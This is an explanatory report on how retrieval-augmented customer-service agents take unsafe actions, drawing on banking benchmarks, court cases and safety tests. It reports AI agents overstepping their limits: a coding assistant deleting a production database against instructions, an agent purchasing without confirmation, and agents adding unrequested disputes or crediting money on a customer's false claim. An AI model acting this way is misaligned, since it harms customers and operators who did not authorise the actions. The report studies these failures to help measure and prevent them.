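# Safety of retrieval-augmented dialogue agents: where unsafe actions arise and how to limit them

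## What does a retrieval-augmented assistant do in one turn, and when is its action unsafe?

A retrieval-augmented dialogue agent is a language model that talks with a user, searches documents and records during the conversation, and acts on what it finds, for example by cancelling a bank card or refunding a ticket. Banks and airlines use such agents, or simpler forerunners, for customer service. The language model only produces text. The software around it makes it an agent by recognising certain pieces of that text as requests to other programs, called tool calls, and carrying them out. Some tool calls are read actions, which only fetch information. Others are write actions, which change something outside the conversation and pose most of the danger.

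The agent has to search because the model's training text doesn't contain the bank's internal rules or the state of anyone's account. It searches using a retriever, the component that takes a query and returns text. The model's context is everything it can see when it chooses its next step, including the operator's instructions, the conversation, the retrieved text and the results of earlier tool calls. If a fact is missing from the context, the model can only guess at it.

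### One turn, step by step

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents of this kind in a simulated bank called τ-Banking. One of its cases is the running example here. A customer has lost a wallet with bank cards in it and asks the agent to freeze a card. Given the card's transaction history, the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead, which the agent can't tell from the customer's request alone.

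In a longer conversation from the same test, the agent is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and another copy of the model plays the customer. The customer opens by saying that a wallet with two debit cards may be lost. The software adds this message to the context, and the model's next output is a search query beginning "lost wallet debit card freeze lock replace". It then writes a second query about closing a debit card. The customer had not mentioned freezing or closing a card. The model chose those words, and they largely determined which documents the searches returned.

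Most retrievers use either keyword search or embedding search. Keyword search scores each document by the query words it contains. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. Keyword search works well for exact names, such as that of a particular card, but misses pages that make the same point in other words. Embedding search uses a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. This catches paraphrases but can also return a nearly identical page about a sister product. In τ-Banking, either kind of search returns ten documents at a time out of roughly 700, with no limit on the number of searches.

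With the documents in its context, the agent offered to freeze both debit cards. The customer agreed and supplied an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The agent then made eleven tool calls before its next reply. Most of them looked something up or unlocked a tool, one logged the identity check, and two froze the cards. For each call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a card number. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again. After the last call, the agent reported that both cards were frozen and asked about a third card, a credit card it had found in the records. The customer had forgotten that this card was in the wallet too.

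No step in this loop checks whether freezing is the right action. The bank's software will run any well-formed call unless it has been programmed to reject that call.

### Four kinds of retrieved text

An agent like this one retrieves policy documents, live records, descriptions of tools and, in some products, memories of the user. They fail differently.

Policy documents are the operator's written rules. For example, the simulated bank's protocol for closing a credit card account requires the agent to first check for pending disputes, a replacement card in transit and an unpaid balance, and to confirm that the account meets a minimum age. If the retriever misses that page or the model misreads it, the agent can close an account it wasn't allowed to close, or refuse a customer who was entitled to close theirs. The same mistake can recur because the rule applies to many customers.

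Live records are the current entries for accounts, cards and transactions in the operator's database. An error here leads the agent to apply the right rule to the wrong facts. For example, if a customer loses one of two cards and the agent takes the card number from the wrong row, it blocks the card the customer still has.

Tool descriptions give the model each tool's purpose and arguments. In τ-Banking, many tools appear only inside the documents, so an agent that has not found the right page cannot know it is able to cancel a card. It may tell the customer that the bank cannot help, or use the closest tool it has found, which in the wallet case could well be the freeze tool. Misreading a description is worse in one respect, because the call still goes through. One of the bank's pages has instructions for correcting the reward points on a transaction, including a warning to recalculate them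 rather than use the figure in the customer's dispute record. An agent that skips the warning makes a valid call but credits the wrong amount.

Memories are notes that the agent or its software saved from earlier conversations, such as a preferred delivery address. A department usually keeps account records correct, but often nobody does this for memories. If a memory contains an old address, the agent can send a replacement card to a stranger's home even though it followed every rule and read every record accurately.

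All of this arrives in the context as text. Unless the operator labels it, the model has only the wording to distinguish a binding rule from an old note.

### What the agent cannot see

Shi and colleagues formalise the situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of several parties acting in an environment that none of them sees in full. The set of possible states, S = S_db × S_history, contains every combination of a condition of the bank's database and a conversation so far. The agent can see the conversation, but it knows only what its tools have returned and what the customer has told it about the database. The customer has a different and equally incomplete view.

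In the wallet case, the agent also needs to know where the wallet is, which isn't in the database. It can only ask the customer, who may not know yet. In one scripted variation, the agent freezes three debit cards, and the simulated customer then reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket all along. Cancelling all three at the outset would have permanently disabled a card the customer still had. In the longer conversation, the agent reads the transactions on both accounts and cancels the cards only after the customer has searched more and reports that the wallet is definitely gone. The agent can't tell these two customers apart early on because they make the same request.

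The assistant therefore needs both to look up records and to ask the customer, because each provides different facts. A customer's word is good evidence that a wallet is missing, but the assistant has to check the bank's records to learn whether the bank has approved a dispute.

### When an action is unsafe

A precondition is a fact that must hold before a write action is permitted or correct. One precondition for cancelling a debit card is that the caller is the customer. The simulated bank's instructions let the agent accept this after the caller correctly gives two of the customer's date of birth, email, phone number and address. Knowing the customer's full name is not enough. The card number must also belong to the missing card, and the rules for that card must call for cancellation given its transactions.

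An action is unsafe if it can cause harm and the agent's context at the moment of acting does not establish all of the action's preconditions. Statements count as actions if they commit the operator or if the user will rely on them.

Whether an action is safe depends on what the agent had grounds to believe, so a lucky outcome does not make it safe. Shi and colleagues score each conversation by the final state of the bank's database, so an agent can pass if it cancels a card without reading the transactions and happens to be right. The same behaviour could cancel another customer's card that should have stayed open.

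Freezing and cancelling are also very different acts under this definition. The bank has a tool that undoes a freeze, and a mistaken freeze causes the customer some inconvenience. Cancellation is permanent, and for one of the two accounts in the longer conversation, the bank requires a 48-hour wait after closure before anyone may order a replacement. It seems reasonable to require more evidence for cancelling than for freezing.

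Many failures are not unsafe in this sense, such as asking for the same phone number twice, making a malformed tool call that the software rejects, or giving a wrong answer that nobody acts on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that average success rates don't show this difference, because they count a formatting error and a deleted file alike. Its examples of serious failures include an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

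Their own measure separates how often an agent breaks its constraints from how badly. A second language model judges each task for violations and grades them as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is then

R = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation).

An agent that breaks a rule in 16% of tasks, always trivially, scores 1 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.96. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks and does grave damage every time gets the same score, though few banks would consider the two equally acceptable. Because averages can hide this difference, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

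### Refusing, waiting and acting in the wrong order

An agent can also be unsafe by failing to act, for example by leaving the lost card active for a thief to use. A definition of unsafe actions that covers only database writes and promises excludes such failures, but safety engineering has a broader one that includes them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in controlled systems. In this method, an unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For every action, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller fails to take it, takes it and thereby causes the hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

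All four apply to bank cards. Failing to freeze a lost card leaves it usable, and a freeze that stays on after the wallet is found leaves the owner without a means of payment. Timing matters even in the successful conversation above, where the agent unfroze both lost cards before closing them, which made them briefly usable again. Order matters when another of Shi and colleagues' customers asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that sequence. The bank refuses a business account to anyone with a closed account on file, so closing the savings account first prevents the customer from opening the business account, although the bank would grant each request on its own.

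Delay can also cause the user to lose a legal right. A lawyers' analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, gives the example of a customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite, accurate reply, but whose dispute never reaches the disputes department. In the United States, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, requires a bank to follow a set procedure once it receives a qualifying oral or written notice of an error. Regulation Z, which covers credit, generally requires written notice at an address the creditor has named, within 60 days after the creditor sends the first statement showing the error. Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on the rule and the channel, so the customer may miss the deadline even if the chatbot said nothing false.

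An unsafe action, as defined here, requires an act or a statement, so an omission like this one does not count, although it is still a harm. If the chatbot had falsely told the customer that it had opened a dispute, that would have been an unsafe action. Because the definition excludes omissions, a low rate of unsafe actions is not enough to show that an agent is safe without a measure of how often it failed to act when it should have.

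### When a statement is an action

The best-known case of harm by statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund well within the 90 days, but did not get it.

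Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, like any static page. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website over another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

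Air Canada's chatbot stated that a refund was available when the policy ruled one out, and a customer relied on that statement and spent money. That makes the statement an unsafe action, even though the chatbot changed no record. We can learn little about retrieval from this case, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

Lawyers writing in 2026 treat the decision as persuasive but narrow. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites it and a German judgment of May 2026 as early signs that courts will hold chatbots to the same standard as static web content, but finds no similar US ruling yet. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) stresses that liability still depends on what the customer was told, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, and what loss followed.

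The German case involves a chatbot closer to the agents discussed here. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic-treatment company before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Someone had asked the company's chatbot whether its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, but neither man had completed any specialist training. According to the company, the chatbot drew only on website texts and frequently asked questions stored in a vector database, the kind used for embedding search. Both sides accepted that those texts made no false claim about the two men. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the practice as specialists. Perhaps the chatbot wrongly applied their title to the directors, but the court made no finding on the cause.

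The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial acts. It rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots are unreliable and will check their answers, saying that many people trust a machine's answer more than a human's. The company's easy fix counted most against it. After the association's warning letter, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court concluded that the company could have taken these steps before launch. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

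## How often do these agents complete a task correctly, and where do they fail?

The most detailed evidence comes from τ-Banking, the simulated bank in the lost-wallet example. When it came out in March 2026, the best agent completed about a quarter of its tasks. The leading models now complete about half, though neither figure measures safety.

### How the test works

The bank has 698 documents on 21 product categories, totaling about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Shi and colleagues had language models draw up a structured table of products, fees and rules, then turn pieces of it into help articles and internal procedures. They wrote 97 tasks by hand, with some help from the models, and added documents where a task needed them. For every task, two reviewers who had not helped create it checked the expected outcome and worked through at least one way of reaching it.

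An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and the documents hold another 51. So when a search fails, the agent usually can't make the change the task requires, and the failure shows up in the result.

GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, plays the customer. Its script has conditional instructions, such as asking for expedited shipping if the agent offers a choice, and it improvises everything else. For nearly all tasks, the grade depends on the bank's final database. Any difference from the correct database fails the whole task, even if the agent opened two of three accounts correctly.

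### Finding the rules and applying them

To find out how much of the difficulty lay in the search, Shi and colleagues let each model search by keyword, by embedding or through a terminal, where every document is a file the agent can open or scan with ordinary commands. They also ran the models with the required documents in the context and, for some models, with all 698 documents or none. The table gives pass^1, the percentage of attempts that succeeded. A dash means no published figure.

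| Model and reasoning setting | Best search method | Required documents in context | All documents in context | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.52 | 32.73 | 11.86 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 24.74 | 39.69 | too long for the model | 2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 22.42 | 33.76 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 20.62 | 36.34 | 8.76 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 15.72 | 33.25 | 11.08 | 0.77 |
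| GPT-5.2, none | 12.37 | 15.72 | – | – |

Without documents, the agents pass about 2% of the time at best, so general knowledge of how banks work is of little use. The figure isn't zero because two of the 97 tasks only check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when the bank has no information.

Giving Claude Opus 4.5 the right documents, instead of having it search for them, raises its success rate by 15 percentage points, but it still fails 60% of attempts. This suggests that about four in five of its failures with search would have happened even with the right documents. The estimate is rough because an agent given exactly the right pages also doesn't have to read dozens of irrelevant ones, and some of the 15-point gain may come from that rather than from having the missing pages.

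Irrelevant material in the context seems to hurt performance a great deal. GPT-5.2 passed only 11.86% of the time when its context held the whole collection, including every required document. This was less than half its score with search, even though the search missed some pages.

Shi and colleagues also measured document recall, the percentage of required documents that entered the context at any point in the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 57% and GPT-5.2 without reasoning reached 28%. Both used the same embedding search, so the gap must come from the queries each model wrote and how often it searched (8.4 times per task for Opus 4.5 and 4.3 for GPT-5.2). Changing the retriever made much less difference. Averaged over all the models, the two embedding searches and keyword search scored within a quarter of a point of each other, and terminal access scored about two points higher.

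However, finding more of the required documents did not guarantee success. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning found only 43% of them with that same search, well behind Opus, yet completed more tasks (23.45% against 18.30%). Skill at applying rules alone can't explain this, because Opus did better when both had the right documents. GPT-5.2 may have found more of the pages that decided the outcome, or handled irrelevant pages better, but the averages don't show which.

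GPT-5.2 was also much slower than Opus. In the terminal set-up that gave the best score, its median reply took 187 seconds, compared with 21 for Opus. The providers' servers may explain some of the difference, but three minutes is a long wait for someone whose card has been stolen.

### The same task four times

A bank also needs to know whether an agent that handled a request correctly yesterday will do so again today. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k independent trials. If the agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

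C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The formula gives the fraction of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, and the benchmark score is its average over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials. Its pass^1 is 3/4. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 1/2. One of the four possible groups of three contains only successes, so its pass^3 is 1/4. The only group of four includes the failure, so its pass^4 is zero.

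The best pass^4 at launch was 13.40%, from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and embedding search, which had a pass^1 of 24.74%. If all the tasks were equally hard for the agent and the trials were independent, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.2474⁴, or about 0.4%. The measured figure is more than thirty times that, so some tasks must be far easier for the agent than others.

It is possible to work out how the tasks divide. Each one had four trials, and the four published scores (pass^2 was 17.01% and pass^3 was 14.43%) fit only one set of counts:

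| Successes in four trials | Number of tasks | Number expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 0 | 57 | 31 |

The agent completed 13 tasks every time, which accounts for 52 of its 96 successes, and it never completed 57 others. Claude Opus 4.5, with the right documents in its context, always completed 26 tasks and never completed 43.

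A separate rerun found the same clustering. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Mistral Large, an open-weights model, using keyword search. It failed 84 of the 97 tasks in all four trials. Their company sells a memory system for agents, and they wanted to see whether the model could learn from its failures. After each failed attempt, they showed it the correct sequence of actions and let it save a rule for next time. It then completed 22 of the 84 tasks at least once, but never completed the other 62.

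This clustering lets an operator find many of the tasks that an agent reliably gets wrong by running each kind of request a few times before launch. The bank can send those tasks to a person, since letting the agent try again won't help much. The 27 tasks with mixed results are harder to catch, because the agent may well complete one in a demonstration and then fail it with a customer.

### Four recurring mistakes

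Shi and colleagues used language models to explain why conversations failed, then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe together cover a little under half of the failures. Each group's share is approximate and depends on how accurate the models' diagnoses are.

The largest group of failures, at about 23%, combines inefficient searching with unwarranted assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also describe referral bonuses for other accounts. Asking the customer which type of account they meant would have resolved the ambiguity.

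About 14.5% of failures involve products whose terms depend on one another. For example, a customer wants the highest interest rate on savings and is willing to open other products to get it. Some documents advertise a higher rate for customers who pair a savings account with a particular credit card, but other savings accounts pay even more without a card. Many agents chose the advertised bonus without comparing the total rates.

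In another 5% or so, the agent takes the steps in the wrong order. For example, one customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the dispute has to be resolved first. Agents tended to handle the requests in the order the customer listed them.

In the last group, about 4%, agents trust the customer too much. In the example, an agent files a dispute and the bank's system replies that it is under review. Later the customer says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents applied the credits without rechecking the record, which would have taken a single read action.

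The bank pays out money on a false claim only in the last example, which comes from the smallest group. The savings customer loses some interest, and the customer with the referral question gets an incomplete answer. Ranking failures by frequency is therefore a poor guide to which ones to fix first.

In a later review of thousands of conversations, Shi and colleagues also found that many models carry out the correct actions and then add one that seems helpful but that the customer never agreed to, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. The database comparison detects this error because the extra record makes the final state wrong. A score that counted only completed required actions would miss it.

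### Scores since March 2026

The same review covered 11 newer model variants, each with keyword search, embedding search and a terminal. GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting came first, with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. That pass^4 is about 50% higher than the best at launch, which was 13.40%. Shi and colleagues say that pass^4 has more than doubled, but they are comparing it with the 9.3% that GPT-5.2 scored with the terminal. GPT-5.5 also needed fewer searches than GPT-5.2, 9.1 per task compared with 19.4, because its queries were more precise.

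Scores have risen again since then, but the best agents still fail nearly half the time. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The order of the top three means very little, because there are only 97 tasks and each is worth about one percentage point.

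Comparisons between testers' results are also unreliable because the testers don't all run the same test. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, part of an open-source collection of AI tests published by the UK government, offers a simple text search by default and warns that its banking results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes adding an instruction to stop the simulated customer from ending conversations too early. The change is sensible, but it makes those scores harder to compare with others.

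The tasks can also be wrong, and the older tests in this family had serious problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *SABER* (2025) reports, for example, that the airline's booking policies contradicted each other and that some retail customers asked to pay "with the credit card" when they had several on file. An agent could make a reasonable choice on such a task and still fail it.

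Sierra, which develops these tests and also builds customer-service agents, has since repaired many of them. Its March 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, added the banking tasks and corrected the airline, retail and telecom ones, partly in response to outside audits. Inspect Evals found that a banking tool for reporting interest discrepancies silently fails to save the report. This doesn't affect the scores, because the same code produces both the agent's database and the correct one.

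τ-Banking may contain more errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-use tests, including τ²-Bench, the predecessor of τ³-Bench, and disagreed with the automatic grading in 92 cases (18.5%). The audit doesn't cover τ-Banking, and the worked solutions by τ-Banking's reviewers should have caught many such errors. But in the results, a task with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that no agent can complete, so some of the 57 tasks that GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt could be faulty.

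### Failing a task is not the same as causing harm

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average success rate counts harmless and harmful failures alike. It can also miss unsafe behaviour in conversations that pass. For example, an agent might read out an account balance before checking who is calling, then complete the identity check and everything else correctly. The final database would be correct despite the early disclosure. A false promise about a refund, like the one Air Canada's chatbot made, wouldn't change the database either.

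*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) separates these outcomes. It tests agents on 356 office tasks using real software in a sealed-off environment, including a web browser, a file system and a chat tool with simulated colleagues. Every task contains an opportunity to do harm, such as leaking a private key or deleting important files. Some users and colleagues are malicious, while others make innocent requests that have an easy but dangerous solution.

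A second language model reads the agent's steps and labels each run safe, unsafe or a failure. A run is safe if the agent refuses a harmful request or completes the task while avoiding the danger. It is unsafe if the agent carries out the harmful action or tries to. It is a failure if the agent never reached the danger, perhaps because it couldn't log in to a website or download a file. A separate script checks the final state of the files and websites for actual damage.

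Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of runs failed in this way before reaching the risky point. Of the remaining runs, the judging model labelled 49% unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These are 2025 models, and the tasks were designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often a bank's agent would do harm in ordinary use.

Once they reached the danger, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 52.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 62.8%. But GPT-5 reached the danger more often, so across all runs it was unsafe in about 34%, compared with about 32% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer on the total because it was less competent and so had fewer chances to do damage. An incompetent agent can look safe for this reason, and its rate of unsafe actions could rise as it gets better at its job.

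The script and the judge also gave quite different results. For o3-mini, the script found damage in only 32% of the runs that reached the danger, less than half the judge's figure. The script couldn't detect failed attempts or harm done through words. The judge also missed some harm. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model, it rated a run safe when the script had found real damage, often in tasks involving passwords and other credentials. τ-Banking relies almost entirely on script-based checks.

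### What a simulated customer leaves out

In these tests, the model playing the customer may make mistakes that cause a good agent to fail. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations, and they found errors serious enough to block the task in only four, about 2%. This suggests that the simulated customer rarely causes a failure, but not that real customers behave like it. Real people vary in how much they know about banking and may write ungrammatical or ambiguous messages, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves much of this out.

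Sierra tested three voice agents on customer-service tasks, first with clean audio and then with accents, background noise, poor connections and customers who interrupt. The agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks with clean audio, but only between 26% and 38% in the harder conditions. A misheard letter in a name or email address often caused an agent to fail the identity check and every step after it. Typed conversations avoid mishearing, though customers can still mistype their email addresses.

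The simulated customers are also mostly honest. The one who lies about an approved dispute follows a script and doesn't change tactics if the agent refuses. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against callers who adapt their attempts at fraud, points out that τ-Banking measures how well an agent completes legitimate requests. Against a fraudster, the right outcome may be to refuse, to call in a person or to leave the account blocked. An agent that has learned to be as helpful as possible could do well on τ-Banking and badly on FraudBench.

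Even when customers are honest, a test can only reveal violations of rules that its tasks give the agent a reason to break. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), which is not the audit of the same title, examined how many of the airline's rules the 50 corrected airline tasks test in this way. Two language models were asked which rules each customer's request would violate. Only 31% of the rules came up in at least three tasks according to one model, and 46% according to the other. An agent could ignore many of the remaining rules and lose few points, if any.

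## What goes wrong when the search returns only part of what is needed?

Even Claude Opus 4.5 found only 57% of the documents its τ-Banking tasks required. This leaves the agent with partial context, meaning context that lacks a fact the next action depends on. The agent can still write a fluent reply and a valid tool call, so an observer would not notice the omission. Searches miss information partly because people rarely put everything a search needs into one message.

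### From messages to search queries

An airline customer might write "I need to cancel a flight", then "the Friday one", then "it's part of a group booking". If the software searches with each message as it arrives, the search for "the Friday one" finds nothing useful. The customer mentions the group booking last, perhaps after the agent has already answered, even though it may determine whether a refund is due.

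*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) measured how search quality changes over a conversation. Annotators held 110 conversations with a live retrieval system, on subjects from personal finance to cloud software, and marked the passages relevant to each question. The best retriever's top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions, but only 47% for later ones.

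References back to earlier turns explain only a little of that drop. Later questions that made sense on their own reached 48%, compared with 42% for those that didn't. The opening questions may have been easier, since most came from existing question sets or from documents chosen in advance, while annotators had to make the later questions move on to new passages.

The software can send the retriever the latest message, several messages joined into one, or a version of the latest message that a language model has rewritten to stand alone. For example, after a question about Apple's chief executive, the model can rewrite "its address?" as "What is the address of Apple Inc?".

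Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search*, compared these options on TopiOCQA, a collection of conversations that change topic often, and QReCC, whose conversations mostly stay on one topic. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first 20 results included at least one relevant passage. All the options used the same embedding search.

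| Text sent to the retriever | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Latest message and the last three exchanges | 33.4 | 69.1 |
| Whole conversation | 29.3 | 67.4 |
| Rewritten by T5QR, a small specialised model | 42.2 | 49.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo | 71.2 | 80.2 |

Searching with the whole conversation works slightly worse than searching with the last few exchanges, because earlier topics bring back pages about those topics. A good rewrite of the query does best on both collections, though GPT-4 Turbo takes about 1.3 seconds to produce each one. A poor rewrite can do harm. On QReCC, T5QR's queries scored almost 20 points lower than the unedited recent messages. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to rewrites that summarise too much and drop details the search needed. For example, a rewriter that turns "the Gold card I opened in March" into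 "the customer's credit card" removes the words that identify the right page.

One remedy is to search with both the user's latest message and a rewrite of it. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a retrieval competition, joined the message to a rewrite by GPT-5.2, and this consistently beat using either one alone. The combined query keeps the user's own wording and adds what the user left unsaid.

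Unlike Yang's group, Katsis and colleagues found that searching with the latest message worked better than searching with the joined conversation, which kept returning the same passages. The results probably differ because the conversations Katsis and colleagues used contain on average only 1.3 questions that refer back with a word such as "it", so most of the latest messages were already usable queries. Rewriting the latest message raised the best retriever's score only from 49% to 52%.

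An agent like the one in τ-Banking writes its own search queries and can search again when the results look poor. It can also leave a detail out of a query, and no separate component restores it.

### The same question, whole and in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models without retrieval, giving them the same instructions either all at once or split into pieces, called shards, and revealed one per turn. Performance was 39% lower on average with the split instructions across six kinds of task, such as writing code. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting them into just two pieces made both tested models less reliable. The researchers called the effect getting "lost in conversation".

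Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added a search before every reply. They took 750 questions that each require several facts and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten language models and seven retrieval methods, plus a control without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini played the user. Every question appeared in three conditions:

- full: the original question in one message
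- concatenated: all the clues as a list in one message
- sharded: one clue per message

The score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The total loss splits into two parts:

full − sharded = (full − concatenated) + (concatenated − sharded).

The first bracket gives the loss from rewording the question as a list of clues, and the second gives the further loss from spreading those clues over several turns.

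On average, the sharded conversations scored 5.1 points (11.7%) lower than the full questions when each search used all the user's messages so far, and 7.1 points (16.3%) lower when it used only the latest message. The table breaks down the loss for some of the methods when the search used all the messages, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Retrieval method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total |
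|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Embedding search | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Handa and Azad use "lost in translation" for the damage done by rewording a question as a list of clues. Keyword search found 46% of the needed passages with the original question but only 19% with the clues, even though both carry the same information. Searching again at every turn recovered some of the loss. HippoRAG has a language model pick out the names in the query, then looks them up in a graph built from the documents, so the phrasing around the names matters much less.

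In the paper, "lost in conversation" refers only to cases where the search succeeded and the model still answered badly. In 54,876 matched pairs, both the full and the sharded version had retrieved every needed passage at some point. The full version scored 73.7 and the sharded version 62.1. The gap ranged from 4 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19 for Qwen3-14B and was generally largest for the smallest models.

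Some of that gap may come from the set-up. Handa and Azad define the model's input as the conversation so far and the passages for the current turn, so a passage found on the second turn would be gone by the fourth unless a reply had repeated its contents. The software in τ-Banking keeps every tool result in the context, which should reduce this loss. But GPT-5.2 scored poorly with the whole document collection in its context, which suggests that keeping everything can also hurt performance.

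The results also became less repeatable. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. This gap rose 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7. The 90th percentile score fell by only 1.9 points, while the 10th percentile score fell by 8.2.

The test scores each conversation by its best answer, even if earlier answers were wrong. This leniency matters for agents that act. In one sample, the user wants to know when a *Real Housewives* series started, the one set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. After two clues, Llama 3.3 70B gave the start date of the New York series, while also asking which city the user meant. Two clues later, a search showed that WEKL is in Georgia, and the model gave the correct date for Atlanta. The early mistake did not lower its score, but if the model had cancelled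 a booking based on its first answer, the correction would have come too late.

These losses are not estimates for a real bank or airline. Eight of the ten models were of modest size with open weights, and nearly all ran with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model in the test, reasoned before answering and still lost 5.4 points. The simulated user also gives only one clue at a time, which Laban's group concedes can seem unrealistic.

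### Repairing the loss by restating the request

Handa and Azad tested whether repeating the clues together helps when a question arrives in pieces. They used three of the models and searched with only the latest message. In one version, a final extra message repeated every clue. This recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for HippoRAG and two other methods that extract names or keywords before searching, bringing them back to roughly their performance on the full question. The other four methods, including keyword and embedding search, recovered only 7% to 39%.

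In practice nobody knows which message will be the last, so another repair tested was to repeat all the earlier clues in every message. The methods that extract names or keywords again recovered nearly everything. Embedding search and two others recovered 38% to 49%, and keyword search did worse than with no repair.

The remedy depends on the retriever because the restatement is also the next search query, and conversational fragments make a poor query. Keyword search scored almost 12 points higher with the original question than with the same content written as a list. Operators who use ordinary keyword or embedding search will probably get better results by having the model write the whole request as one clear question than by pasting the user's messages together.

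### Does the model notice that something is missing?

A good query can still return too little, and the agent should then search again, ask or decline. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that software can use to test for this. The context is sufficient if and only if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that places him in Paris is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

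This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can check whether the context is sufficient before the agent replies. For the same reason, a context that supports a wrong answer counts as sufficient.

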